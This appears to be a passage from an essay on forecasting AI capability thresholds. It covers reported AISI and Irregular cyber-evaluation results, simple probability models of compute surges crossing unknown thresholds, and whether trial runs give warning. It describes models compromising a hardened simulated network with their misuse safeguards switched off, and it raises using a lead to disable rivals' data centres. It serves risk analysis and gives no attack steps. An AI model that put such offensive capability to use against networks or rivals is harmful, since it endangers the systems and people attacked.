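In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a sharper result on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than the one from April and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the result shows what they can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

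On a broader test, the change between the same generations looks more gradual. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The odds of solving a challenge rose about 3.5-fold. If errors on a long chain of independent steps fell by the same factor, a success rate of 20% would rise to 63%, a big improvement but far smaller than a jump from no successes to all successes. Either AISI's network depended on a few abilities that improved much more than average, or the small number of runs made the change look sharper than it was.

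### What a threshold changes about a lead

A threshold doesn't make a surge worth more years. With tenfold software progress, the ordinary trend adds 1.7 OOMs of effective compute a year. A threshold x OOMs above today's best model is then x / 1.7 years away on the trend. Suppose one developer gets a hundredfold jump in compute overnight. It crosses any threshold within the next two OOMs at once, and its rivals follow x / 1.7 years later:

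| Distance to the threshold | How long the developer is alone beyond it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 OOM | 3.5 months |
| 1 OOM | 7 months |
| 2 OOMs | 14 months |

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within those two orders of magnitude, the surge is worth seven months on average. It is worth the full 1.2 years only if the threshold is at the very top of that range. If the surge takes two years to carry out, the developer is alone past the threshold for at most four months.

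A new capability can change how much anyone can do with a seven-month lead. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models like Mythos Preview did a year's worth of penetration testing (looking for ways into a system) in under three weeks. At that rate, seven months would be enough for about ten years' worth of testing. This is one company's account of defensive work, and attackers face obstacles that testers don't. Still, it shows why months of lead can be a poor measure when the new capability speeds up the work itself.

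A head start in a decisive technology doesn't always last. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Whether a few months would be enough for a lasting advantage depends on whether the leader could use them to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as disabling their data centres. The years-of-trend formula doesn't measure whether it could.

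### The odds of crossing an unknown threshold

Nobody knows how much compute the important thresholds need, but a simple model gives a sense of the odds. Suppose one threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next R orders of magnitude of effective compute. A surge that covers J of them crosses it with probability:

chance of crossing = J / R

An overnight hundredfold jump has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold if R is ten and a 50% chance if R is four. A surge that takes two years finishes only 0.6 OOM ahead of the trend. The last column gives the chance that the threshold lies in that gap, meaning the project has crossed it and its rivals have not.

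| Range in which the threshold may lie | Overnight hundredfold jump crosses it | Two-year surge crosses it and the trend has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 OOMs | 20% | 6% |
| 6 OOMs | 33% | 10% |
| 4 OOMs | 50% | 15% |

A 6% chance is low for an investor hoping for a breakthrough but high for a government worried that a rival might gain a decisive weapon.

The model assumes that nothing is known about where in the range the threshold lies, which is rarely true. Test results may show that a threshold is close, as the half-completed attacks did before Mythos Preview. The odds also change as compute grows. If the threshold turns out not to be in the first two of ten OOMs, the chance that it is in the next two is 2/8, or 25%.

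There may also be many thresholds, since any ability that matters to a war or an election could have one. If five independent thresholds are spread over ten OOMs, an overnight hundredfold jump has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of crossing at least one. With ten thresholds, the chance is 89%. Having more thresholds strengthens the objection, but it also makes crossings common even without a jump. At 1.7 OOMs a year, the trend alone would cross one of the ten every seven months on average, and most of them would presumably matter less than nuclear weapons.

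### Whether trial runs would give enough warning

Defenders of the original argument reply that a developer would see a threshold coming. Before a 10,000-fold jump, the developer can do a hundredfold trial run, which adds only 1% to the cost and produces an intermediate model. The developer can study that model and fix whatever is dangerous about it before continuing. For a hundredfold surge, a tenfold trial adds 10% to the cost.

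A trial run of an intermediate model, with ten times the original compute, gives useful warning if somebody tests the right task often enough. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, a model with 95% reliability per step finishes 0.6% of the time. A tenfold increase in compute raises that to 9%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 34%. In 30 attempts, the intermediate model has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 16% for the original model. In only three attempts, the intermediate model's chance is about one in four.

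The delay is harder to dismiss. Unless the project runs a 100-day trial while it waits for its data centres, the trial could use up nearly all of a four-month lead, and a government that believed it was in a race might skip it.

Another objection to the defenders is that capability could jump if someone finds a new design whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's did, and quickly gives it 10,000 times the compute. Safety measures developed for the old design might not work on the new one. The defenders answer that people try new designs at small scale first, so scaling up always produces intermediate models. Mythos Preview gives them some support. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Anthropic therefore had an intermediate model to examine, and it restricted the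 final one.

It is less clear that anyone would know which ability to examine. GPT-3 fitted the scaling law, but people couldn't tell from that what it would be able to do. In one exchange, a critic asked who had predicted in 2018 that a model of roughly that size would learn new tasks from a few examples. A defender of trend-based forecasting couldn't name anyone, and replied that predicting a specific ability is a far narrower task than predicting general performance. That is true, but governments mostly need to know about specific abilities.

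Critics also argue that gradual progress can surprise people who aren't watching it. Early cars were worse than horses and drew little attention, so someone in the horse trade could have been surprised by them despite their long, gradual development. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth exponential curve in early 2020, yet most governments were unprepared. On this view, what matters is whether progress is slow enough for armies, companies and legislatures to respond, and even smooth progress can be too fast for them.

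Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the pace of progress surprised even the specialists at AISI in December 2026, although they had spent the year building harder tests because models were passing the old ones. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), they had expected the new network to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had access to the models and published what it found. If a secret project reached the same capability, its rivals would have no intermediate results to warn them, and they might first learn of the capability when somebody used it against them.
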